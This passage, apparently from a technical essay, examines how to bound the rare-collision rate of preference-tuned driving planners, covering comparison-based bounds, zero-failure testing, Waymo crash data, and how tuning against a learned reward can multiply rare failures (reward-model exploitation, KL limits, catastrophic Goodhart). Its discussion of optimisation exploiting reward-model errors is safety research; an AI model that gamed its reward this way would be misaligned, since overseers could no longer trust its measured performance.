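The first two datasets emphasise safety, and their comparisons covered general tasks poorly. A developer who trains on ordinary driving but cares about collisions has the opposite mismatch. Connectivity can be computed from the data, so an assessor can ask for it with collision pairs as the test set. But a perfect result would show only that the reward model orders every pair correctly, not how often the planner collides.

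An assessor also cannot infer the failure rate from the share of pairs that contain a failure, because that share depends on how the team built the pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) studies a common method in which the team samples $N$ responses, takes the best as the winner, and takes either the worst or a random one of the others as the loser. A larger $N$ gives better winners, but the paper shows that what the reward model learns also depends on which comparisons the method provides. If a planner collides in 1% of its attempts at a difficult scenario and the team samples eight attempts, about 7.7% of the pairs contain a collision when the loser is the worst attempt, and about 1.1% when it is a random one.

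### A bound from a benchmark with a known failure rate

The strongest case for using comparisons relies on a number that the labels don't provide, the failure rate of a benchmark driver. Suppose the developer draws scenarios at random from real use and has both the new planner and the benchmark handle each one. The benchmark could be an older planner or a human, with a known failure rate $p_0$ on the same mix of scenarios. Annotators see both results and always prefer a non-failure to a failure.

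The bound that follows is an original derivation, not a published result. Whenever the new planner fails, the benchmark either fails too or does not, so

$$\theta = P(\text{both fail}) + P(\text{only the new planner fails}).$$

The first term is at most $p_0$, because the benchmark fails in all of those scenarios. In every scenario that counts towards the second term, the annotators prefer the benchmark, so this term is at most $\ell$, the share of comparisons that the new planner loses. Therefore

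$$\theta \le p_0 + \ell.$$

Swapping the two drivers also shows that $\theta$ is at least $p_0$ minus the share of comparisons that the new planner wins. Neither step uses the Bradley–Terry model or any scores.

The argument is sound, but the bound it gives is too loose to be useful. Suppose the benchmark causes 0.2 serious collisions per million scenarios, and the new planner loses 40% of its comparisons and wins or ties the rest, which is a good result. The bound on the new planner's rate is then 400,000.2 serious collisions per million scenarios. If annotators had to pick a winner, two equally good planners would each lose half of their comparisons, and the bound would be at least 50% however safe they both were.

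The bound falls to one per million only if the new planner loses at most 0.8 comparisons per million. A single loss in the developer's 50,000 pairs is already a rate of 20 per million. Even with no losses, the developer would have to allow for chance, and so would need to know how many trials are enough. Almost all losses will be about comfort, progress or style, but each counts as a possible collision in the bound.

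The benchmark's own rate is less of an obstacle. Waymo publishes estimates for human drivers in the areas where its taxis operate, adjusted for where in each city the taxis drive. Human drivers have an estimated 0.23 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.01 for Waymo's own cars through March 2026. At an average of 20 miles per hour, a million ten-second scenarios cover about 56,000 miles, so the human rate is about 0.013 crashes per million scenarios, well below the developer's threshold.

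However, the developer can't copy the figure directly into its calculation. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, while the developer counts only serious collisions that its planner caused. The figure also has to match the developer's operational distribution, since the human rate is 0.12 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.44 in San Francisco, nearly four times as high. And $p_0$ has to be the rate for the people who drove in the comparisons. If trained test drivers recorded the developer's logs, the developer can't use the general public's crash rate.

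The set-up also needs a simulator for at least one of the two results, because two cars cannot drive through the same real moment. If other road users in the simulator behave unrealistically, the annotators may be comparing a real near miss with a simulated collision that would never have happened, or the reverse.

The closest published work, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, uses the failure history of existing systems to assess a new one that people believe to be better. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the underlying statistical approach. The assessor states a few beliefs about the system, considers every prior distribution that agrees with them, and keeps the most pessimistic conclusion. This method can start from evidence that the new system fails no more often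 than the old one. Winning 60% of preference comparisons doesn't provide that evidence, because a planner can win on comfort and still collide more often.

### Recording the reason for each loss

The bound becomes much tighter if annotators write down why the new planner lost. The second term in the derivation covers only scenarios in which the new planner failed and the benchmark did not, so losses for any other reason can be left out. If $\ell_F$ is the share of comparisons that the new planner loses because it failed, then

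$$\theta \le p_0 + \ell_F.$$

Here is how the 40% might divide up:

| Reason for the loss | Losses per million comparisons |
|---|---|
| Less comfortable | 250,000 |
| Slower progress | 149,000 |
| Smaller safety margin, no collision | 999.7 |
| Serious collision | 0.3 |
| Total | 400,000 |

With $p_0$ at 0.2 per million, the bound falls from 400,000.2 to 0.5 per million, and the developer's claim holds.

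This works because "the new planner caused a serious collision" is an absolute label. Annotators who can apply it could label every trajectory the new planner drives and count the collisions, without using the benchmark. The comparison still saves some labelling, because the new planner loses every pair in which it fails and the benchmark doesn't. Annotators therefore need to look for collisions only in the 40% of pairs that the new planner lost. The term $p_0$ accounts for the failures in the other 60%.

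Annotators will also miss some failures, for example because a three-second clip may end before the impact. If they miss a fraction $m$ of the cases in which only the new planner failed, the bound becomes $p_0 + \ell_F/(1-m)$. In the example, missing half of these cases raises the bound from 0.5 to 0.8 per million, and missing three quarters raises it to 1.4, which is above the claimed limit. The developer can estimate $m$ by mixing known collisions into the annotators' work.

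Some annotators may see a failure and prefer it anyway. The two raters who worked with Mbrice and colleagues often preferred sacrificing the car itself to protecting it. If the car's own crash counts as a serious collision, judgements like theirs would violate the assumption behind the bound.

### Fixing the zero point of the scale

Economists and psychologists have looked for ways to give a comparison scale a meaningful zero. A common one is to add an outside option, which lets a person reject everything on offer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply this to reward models. The outside option gets a score of 0, and the probability that a person chooses option $i$ becomes

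$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting everything. A positive score now means that people would usually accept the option, and a negative score that they would usually reject it.

This distinguishes the two versions of the overtaking example. The model predicts that annotators reject both trajectories 17% of the time when the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, and more than 99.9% of the time when they are −8.8 and −9.6.

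Rho and Lee warn against changing the proportion of rejections in the data, because this moves the zero. If a team threw away nine out of ten "reject both" answers to balance its dataset, every score would rise by $\log 10$, or about 2.3. A trajectory with a true score of −2, which annotators would accept only 12% of the time if they saw it alone, would then score 0.3 and look acceptable. Discarding all such answers, as Seneviratne and colleagues did with "both bad", removes the zero.

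Rho and Lee tested the method on a small language model that wrote film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. They counted false acceptances, which were reviews that the reward model rated acceptable but the classifier did not. Over 1,000 prompts, these rose from 104 to 210 when the system picked the best of 32 reviews instead of writing one. Using a stricter threshold and generating the reviews in two batches cut them to 63. Even then, the reward model accepted 15.8% of the unacceptable reviews it judged. With a known zero, a reward model can classify behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, but its error rate can still be far higher than one in a million.

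An outside option also misses some failures. If one trajectory crashes and the other is fine, the annotator picks the good one, and the record looks the same as if both had been fine. A survey in Barcelona, described in *Dealing with the health state ‘dead’ when using discrete choice experiments*, avoided this problem by asking 400 people to choose between pairs of health states and also to say, for each state separately, whether it was worse than being dead. The equivalent for driving is to ask whether each trajectory involved a serious collision.

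Health researchers have the most experience with this problem because they need values on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead. Their results show how much can depend on the choice of zero. Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, analysed the choices of 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago in four ways. They fixed the zero either at immediate death or at a life of zero length, and assumed either that people value future years as much as the present or that they discount them. The value of the worst health state came out as follows:

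| | Zero at immediate death | Zero at a life of zero length |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.34 | −1.03 |
| Discounting | −0.21 | −0.54 |

So the worst state can come out well above death or far below it in the same survey, depending on the analyst's assumptions. The last combination came closest to the value of −0.61 from a separate study, in which trained interviewers asked people to trade years of life for better health.

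Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, analysed a survey about general quality of life among people aged 65 and over in England. Only 26% of respondents clearly met the assumptions of the usual choice model. Some people never choose death because they hold that life is always worth living, and the model can represent this only with an infinite difference in score. When the researchers varied the share of such people in the sample, states with a low quality of life switched between better and worse than death.

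Annotators who never accept a serious collision create the same difficulty for a reward model, although the benchmark bound relies on such annotators. In a Bradley–Terry model, their choices would push a collision's score down without limit, so the final score would depend on details such as how long training runs.

Even if a developer finds the cut-off for failure on its scale, small errors can greatly change the estimated failure rate, because the rate comes from the far tail of the distribution. With standard normal scores, moving the cut-off from −4.75 to −4.25 raises the rate from 1 to about 11 failures per million. If the scores instead follow a logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which looks similar in the middle but has heavier tails, a cut-off of −4.75 gives about 180 failures per million. The developer can tell these cases apart only by observing enough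 of the planner's worst driving.

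## How much data a bound on a rare failure needs

To claim fewer than one serious collision per million scenarios with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 3 million independent scenarios without a serious collision. The 50,000 labelled pairs contain only 100,000 trajectories, about one-thirtieth of that number, which would be too few even if annotators had recorded whether each trajectory ended in a serious collision.

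### The 3/n rule

Suppose the planner fails with probability $\theta$ in each scenario, and the result of one scenario doesn't affect the next. The chance of $n$ scenarios without a failure is then $(1-\theta)^n$. A planner that fails once per million scenarios has a 37% chance of getting through a million of them cleanly, so a clean million is weak evidence. Its chance of getting through 3 million is only 5%. The 95% limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had a 5% chance:

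$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard ISO 21448 contains the same formula. An annex uses it to set how far a car with automatic emergency braking must drive without braking unnecessarily. Lowering the required confidence from 99% to 90% would only halve the number of clean scenarios the developer needs, from 4.6 million to 2.3 million.

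A planner can meet the claim and still fail this test. The planner in the earlier table caused 0.7 collisions per million scenarios, so it would have only a 12% chance of finishing 3 million without a collision. To have a 90% chance of passing, a planner would need a true rate of about 0.035 per million, 28 times lower than the claim requires.

The developer could instead plan a longer test that allows some failures, using 4.7 million scenarios to allow one failure or 6.3 million to allow two. It must choose the length in advance because, as Betschinske and colleagues warn, extending a failed test raises the chance of passing a bad system. Suppose the developer sets out to run 3 million scenarios but extends the test to 4.7 million whenever it sees one failure. A planner whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

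The rule also assumes that scenarios are independent, but consecutive ten-second scenarios from one drive share the same road, weather and traffic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated that if an assessor has some doubt about independence and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that doubt, confidence in the bound first rises and then falls towards zero as the failure-free record grows. This happens because a poor system can also produce a long failure-free record if easy conditions persist. An assessor should therefore ask how many separate drives, places and days the 3 million scenarios came from.

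### What 50,000 pairs can show

In the best case for the developer, annotators marked every trajectory as a failure or not, the scenarios were a random sample of real use, and the released planner produced both trajectories in each pair. That gives 100,000 trials. At the claimed rate, the expected number of failures is 0.1, and there is about a 90% chance that the dataset contains none. A planner that failed ten times as often as claimed would still have a 37% chance of producing none. If the dataset contains no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, or 30 per million.

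The real bound would probably be weaker, because the two trajectories in a pair start from the same scenario. If they always succeed or fail together, the developer has only 50,000 independent trials and the bound is 60 per million. The same is true if the released planner produced only one trajectory in each pair.

Collecting enough data for this claim is feasible. Three million ten-second scenarios amount to about 8,300 hours of driving, which 50 cars could complete in three weeks at eight hours a day. One person would need four or five working years to watch it all. But the developer would be counting collisions, and asking people which of two trajectories they prefer would not add to the count.

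### Why reward-model accuracy does not help

The developer might instead offer the reward model's accuracy as evidence. Suppose the model correctly ranks 9,990 pairs in a test set of 10,000 that it was not trained on, an accuracy of 99.9%. If 8 of the pairs contain a failure, all 8 could be among the 10 errors. In general, a model with 99.9% accuracy can misrank every pair that contains a failure if such pairs make up less than 0.1% of the test set.

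At the claimed failure rate, a random set of 10,000 pairs has only about a 2% chance of containing any failure. The accuracy figure would then usually measure only choices between acceptable trajectories. Salako and Muhammad mention a similar problem with classifiers, where the area under the ROC curve, a common summary of how well a classifier separates two classes, can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other.

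Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with failures is better, but there may be too few such pairs to set a low limit on the error rate. If 12 pairs show a collision and the reward model ranks all 12 correctly, its true error rate on such pairs could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 collision pairs, all ranked correctly.

### Annotator error at low rates

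Absolute labels are also unreliable when failures are this rare, because false alarms can far outnumber real failures. Suppose annotators watch 3 million trajectories and wrongly report a serious collision in 0.1% of the harmless ones, which produces about 3,000 false alarms. If the planner fails once per million scenarios, the same trajectories contain about 3 real failures, so roughly one report in a thousand is correct. Counting every report as a failure would give a failure rate of about 1,000 per million.

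A second review fixes much of this and takes only about eight hours for 3,000 ten-second clips. If the second annotator has the same error rate as the first and their errors are independent, about 3 false alarms remain, and a third review removes nearly all of those. But the reviewers' errors may not be independent, because a camera angle can make a near miss look like a collision to everyone who watches the clip. If half of the false alarms are of this kind, 1,500 remain no matter how many times the same footage is reviewed.

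Reviewing the reports also can't recover failures that the first annotator missed. If annotators miss a fifth of all failures, the developer needs 3.75 million trajectories without a reported failure instead of 3 million.

Collision sensors and airbag records help with both kinds of error, because they cover every mile driven and don't depend on anyone's attention. They can't show who caused a crash, and they record nothing about a trajectory the car planned but didn't drive. They may also not show how severe a crash was. Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as causing serious injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

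Someone still has to decide which events count as failures. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. That standard cut the count to about 160.

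Interventions are harder to classify. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety driver or a monitoring system brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to use the logs, usually in a simulator, to reconstruct what the planner would have done without the intervention, and the answer depends on how the simulator models other road users. The assessor should ask how many interventions the developer left out of its failure count and who reviewed them.

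### Using prior evidence

The 3/n rule doesn't use anything known about the planner before the test. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. With few or no failures in the data, details of the prior that nobody can justify may determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method from the previous section, needs only a few beliefs instead of a complete prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out the case in which an assessor has confidence $a$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $g$. After $n$ scenarios without a failure, the lowest justified confidence that the rate is below a limit $b$ is

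$$C = \frac{a(1-g)^n}{a(1-g)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

The formula places all of the confidence $a$ at $g$, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It places the remaining probability just above $b$, because among planners that break the claim, those that break it narrowly are the most likely to produce a clean record.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the developer's planner causes at most 0.1 serious collisions per million scenarios. The limit is 1 per million. In 830,000 scenarios, a planner exactly at the goal has a 92% chance of a clean record, and one at the limit has a 44% chance. Confidence in the claim is therefore

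$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.92}{0.9 \times 0.92 + 0.1 \times 0.44} \approx 0.95$$

The requirement depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |

Again assuming perfect absolute labels and no failures, the 100,000 labelled trajectories would raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 90.8%, so almost all of the support for the claim would come from the prior belief. The 95% here is a probability that the claim is true, given the stated beliefs, so it may not satisfy a standard that requires confidence in the earlier sense.

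The main difficulty is justifying the 90%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that support for it could come from the record of similar systems and from a separate safety system, such as one that stops the car, that is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. A high score from the reward model would not justify it. However long the test runs, their method cannot support a limit stricter than the goal, because the stated beliefs don't distinguish between failure rates below the goal.

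A single failure raises the data requirement considerably, because the most pessimistic prior then places the good planner at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, where a failure would be almost impossible. If that rate is one per billion scenarios, the requirement in the example rises from 0.8 million to 7.7 million, compared with 4.7 million for an ordinary test that allows one failure. If it is one per million billion, the requirement is 21 million.

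The amount of data needed also depends on whether the analysis distinguishes types of failure. Salako and Muhammad analysed a safety monitor that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. In one case, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. Regaining 95% confidence took about 10 trillion further correct decisions when the analysis distinguished the two types of error, and about a thousandth as many when it did not. An assessor who receives only the total number of failures can therefore reach an optimistic conclusion, even with a method designed to be pessimistic.

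### Counting more frequent events

A developer can also count a more common event than a serious collision and multiply its rate by the chance that it leads to one. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448 does this for a car that brakes when nothing is there. Harm requires another vehicle close behind, a driver who fails to avoid the collision, and an impact hard enough to injure someone. If these have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 5%, one needless braking event in a thousand causes serious harm. To limit serious harm to one in a million scenarios, the developer could then allow one needless braking event per thousand scenarios, and test that limit with 3,000 clean scenarios instead of 3 million. The calculation covers only this hazard, and the reduction depends entirely on the three probabilities.

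Near misses work in a similar way:

$$\text{collision rate} = \text{near-miss rate} \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{near miss})$$

Each factor's upper limit has its own chance of being wrong, and these chances add up, so two limits at 97.5% confidence give a limit on the product at 95%. Suppose the developer records 100 near misses in a million scenarios. The upper limit on the near-miss rate is then about 122 per million. To show that the rate of serious collisions is below 1 per million, the developer must show that fewer than 1 in 122 near misses ends in one, which takes about 450 near misses without a serious collision. At 100 near misses per million scenarios, collecting 450 would take about 4.5 million scenarios, more than the direct test requires.

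The method therefore saves driving only if the second factor comes from somewhere else, such as a simulator, a test track or an older version of the planner. The developer then has to assume that a near miss is as likely to become a collision in that source as with the new planner on the road. Preference tuning could break this assumption. If annotators dislike hard braking, the tuned planner might have half as many near misses but brake later in those that remain. If the old planner has 100 near misses per million scenarios and 1 in 200 of them becomes a collision, it causes 0.5 collisions per million. If the new one has 50 and 1 in 25 becomes a collision, it causes 2.

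The count of near misses also has to include every route to a collision. A count based on hard braking will leave out cases where the planner never detects a pedestrian and so doesn't brake. Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways of reducing road testing, including the use of near misses, and found that none could fully replace it.

### What road mileage can bound

In 2016, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same arithmetic to road deaths. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues report, the rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a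 death, and one who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the distance in RAND's figure. The upper limits below are based on the company's published results for all its cities. They are calculated from crash counts, which are worked out from the company's percentages.

| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Waymo rate per million miles | 95% upper limit | Human rate per million miles |
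|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

For all three outcomes, the upper limit is far below the human rate. The last row is the least certain because it is based on about three crashes. If three "unknown" cases turned out to be serious, the limit would rise to 0.04, which is still about a fifth of the human rate.

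These are a company's own results, although they use crash reports that it must file with the federal government. The IIHS study is an independent check on less severe crashes. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

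A count of zero failures can mean little when there is little data. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles or Atlanta. Its 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles put an upper limit of 0.04 per million miles on the rate of such crashes, well below the human rate of 0.15. With only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, the limit is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone can't show that the cars are safer than human drivers there.

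Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to show whether their rate of deaths is lower than that of human drivers. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of one and fell, and an oncoming car then struck him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. If the failure event is any fatal crash involving the car, and this was the only one, the upper limit is 1.7 per 100 million miles. If the event is a death that the car caused, and there were none, the limit is 1.1. Neither is below RAND's human rate of 1.09, and that rate is a national average, which makes it a poor benchmark for city streets. Waymo also says that it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes.

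### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company combines them because dividing the data would weaken the statistics, and it uses a separate safety case to approve each new release. Combining the miles is a reasonable way to measure the whole service's effect on road safety, but it doesn't give a bound for the newest version, which may have driven only a small part of the total.

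*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the version of the software that the claim covers. Under this strict rule, the developer must restart its count of scenarios without a failure each time it tunes the planner on new comparisons.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues show how some of the evidence from an old version could carry over to a new one if the assessor has a stated confidence that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support a claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The new version then needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor has no direct belief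 that the new version meets the engineering goal, and doubts that it is as good as the old version, which itself only probably meets the goal.

In the running example, suppose the old planner has completed 830,000 scenarios without a serious collision, and the assessor began 90% confident that it met the goal. After preference tuning, the new planner must complete about 240,000 further scenarios without a serious collision if the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse than the old one, or 2.2 million if the assessor is 80% confident. "No worse" here refers to serious collisions, so winning most of the preference comparisons would not justify that confidence.

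## What training against a learned reward does to rare outcomes

Test results from before preference tuning don't apply to the tuned planner, because tuning changes how often the planner chooses each behaviour and favours behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Even a change that is very small on average can make a one-in-a-million failure thousands of times more common.

### Why tuning finds the reward model's mistakes

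A reward model can be accurate on average and still be a poor training target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training can concentrate on outputs that the reward model scores far too high.

Suppose that once per million scenarios the developer's planner cuts across a cyclist's path and causes a serious collision. No annotator saw an example, and the reward model happens to score this manoeuvre 0.8 above the planner's other trajectories, the same gap as in the overtaking example. The best controller under the tuning objective multiplies the odds of the manoeuvre by $e^{0.8/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the size of the KL penalty. The collision rate rises to about 2.2 per million with $\beta = 1$ and about 3,000 per million with $\beta = 0.1$. The scoring error would barely change the reward model's test accuracy.

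A statistician can sometimes reuse the old planner's test results. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the fact that if the mix of scenarios stays the same, the two planners differ only in how often they choose each trajectory. Weighting each old result by the ratio of the new probability to the old one therefore gives the new failure rate:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid x)}\; \mathbb{1}\{\tau \text{ fails in } x\}\right]$$

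The formula is exact, but an estimate based on it needs examples of failure. If the old planner completed 830,000 scenarios without a serious collision, every term in the average is zero, so the estimate is zero for any new planner, including the one that causes 3,000 collisions per million.

Prinster and colleagues also warn against estimating the risk of several tuned versions and releasing the most heavily tuned one that still looks safe, because this favours versions whose risk was underestimated. If ten versions all have a failure rate exactly at the developer's limit, each has a 5% chance of completing 3 million scenarios without a collision. If their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will do so. An assessor should ask how many versions the developer tested before choosing which to release.

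### How little KL divergence a rare failure needs

A developer might answer that the KL penalty kept the tuned planner close to the old one. But KL divergence is an average, so a rare failure adds very little to it. If the probability of a failure rises from $q$ to $p$ and everything else keeps its relative frequency, the divergence is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred, this is $0.01 \times \ln 10{,}000 + 0.99 \times \ln 0.99$, or about $0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082$ nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

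| New failure rate, starting from 1 per million | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 per million | 0.000014 |
| 1,000 per million | 0.006 |
| 10,000 per million | 0.082 |
| 100,000 per million | 1.06 |

In the overtaking example, the harmless increase in overtaking from 20% to 36% of the time produces a divergence of about 0.067 nats. An assessor who sees a divergence of that size can't tell whether the planner overtakes slow vehicles a little more often or collides thousands of times more often. To guarantee that the failure rate no more than doubles, the developer would have to keep the divergence below about 0.0000004 nats.

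The developer may also underestimate the divergence, because developers usually have to estimate it from a sample of trajectories. If the new failure rate is 10 per million, a sample of 10,000 trajectories has a 90% chance of containing no failures.

### Capping the probability ratio

A cap on the probability ratio gives a much stronger guarantee. If the new planner is never more than $M$ times as likely as the old one to choose any trajectory in any scenario, then

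$$\theta_{\text{new}} \le M\,\theta_{\text{old}}$$

If tuning raises no trajectory's probability by more than a factor of $M$, the failure rate can't grow by more than a factor of $M$ either, because it is the sum of the failing trajectories' probabilities. With a cap of 2, a planner that caused 0.3 serious collisions per million scenarios can cause at most 0.6 per million after tuning. The cap also keeps the KL divergence at or below $\ln M$, but limiting the KL divergence doesn't cap the ratio of a trajectory's new probability to its old one.

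Prinster and colleagues use such a cap to control a tuned system while it runs. Their method records which actions of an older, safe controller violated a constraint, and uses this data to choose how large the cap can be. It then randomly rejects some of the tuned controller's proposals so that the accepted ones respect the cap. They tested it on medical question answering, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules.

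The method needs absolute labels, because someone has to record whether each action violated the constraint. It also needs many of them when the target violation rate is very low. It builds on conformal risk control, a standard calculation that adds one imaginary violation to the data as a precaution, so a target of one violation per million takes about a million labelled cases even if none is a violation. The guarantee covers the expected violation rate, so it isn't a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

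One simple way to cap the failure rate is to leave the planner unchanged and use the reward model only to choose among its plans. If the planner independently samples eight plans and the reward model picks one, the chosen plan can fail only if at least one of the eight does. The failure rate is therefore at most eight times that of a single sampled plan, however bad the reward model is.

A cap on each decision is much weaker than a cap on the whole trajectory. If a ten-second scenario contains 20 decisions and each ratio can be as high as 1.5, the ratio for the whole trajectory can reach $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. A cap does not help if the old planner always chose the same trajectory, because any other trajectory had zero probability and the ratio is infinite.

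The developer still needs a bound on the old planner's failure rate. To support the claim with a cap of 10, the developer must show that the old planner fails less than 0.1 times per million scenarios, which takes 30 million scenarios without a failure. Testing the new planner directly takes only 3 million. The cap therefore saves testing only if the old planner already has a long record.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

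Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models by training against one reward model and judging the results with a more reliable one. As the KL divergence grew, the second model's score rose at first and then fell. KL penalties and early stopping limit this effect, but they don't reveal whether a controller earned its reward or exploited an error.

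*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty can prevent such a decline. It models the learned reward as the true value of a behaviour plus an error. Whether the penalty can prevent the decline depends on how common extreme errors are. The probability of an extreme error falls at least exponentially with its size if the error distribution is light-tailed, as the normal distribution is, and more slowly if it is heavy-tailed.

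If the errors are heavy-tailed, some controllers have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but a true value no better than at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Such a controller produces a few outputs with enormous scores slightly more often. The invented figures below compare a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, with a light tail, where it is $e^{-t}$. Each row raises the average reward by about 10 or more.

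| Score of the favoured outputs | How often the controller produces them | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in reward becomes cheaper as the outputs become more extreme. With a light tail, it doesn't.

The light-tailed result is more encouraging. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. But this result concerns only the average. A planner that saves time on every trip but collides ten times as often could have a higher average value, depending on how heavily the measure weights a collision.

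Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models for language, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha, which scored 16,000 pieces of text written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Both models' scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

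These results make catastrophic Goodhart less likely for these two models, but they don't rule it out. The researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a sample of 16,000 will usually miss an output that occurs once per million. They also think errors in practice depend on true value, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though reward models look light-tailed. Suppose a reward model judges very good and very bad behaviour perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre behaviour. The highest scores can then belong mostly to mediocre behaviour, even though all the errors are light-tailed.

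Many driving scores have a fixed range, so they can't produce the unlimited rewards in the heavy-tailed result. A fixed range also caps the ratio of an outcome's probability after tuning to its probability before. If scores run from 0 to 1, as in the NAVSIM benchmark, the cap for the best controller under the tuning objective is $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. A rare failure can therefore become far more common even if the rewards have no heavy tail.

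### What Rényi regularisation guarantees

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more strongly:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\,\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

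As the order $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes KL divergence. As $\alpha$ grows without bound, the formula becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, so an upper limit on the divergence is equivalent to a cap $M$ on that ratio.

Their main guarantee for tuning is that limiting the Rényi divergence limits how far the average learned reward can rise above its starting value. This covers some heavy-tailed rewards, though not those with tails as heavy as $1/t^3$. The guarantee rules out unlimited inflation of the learned reward, but it does not show whether the true reward improves or how often the system fails.

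The divergence itself does limit the failure rate. The figures below follow from its definition, for a failure that starts at one per million and a divergence of at most 0.082 nats:

| Order of the divergence | Highest possible new failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 10,000 per million |
| 2 | 290 per million |
| 4 | 23 per million |
| 10 | 4 per million |
| No limit (ratio cap) | 1.09 per million |

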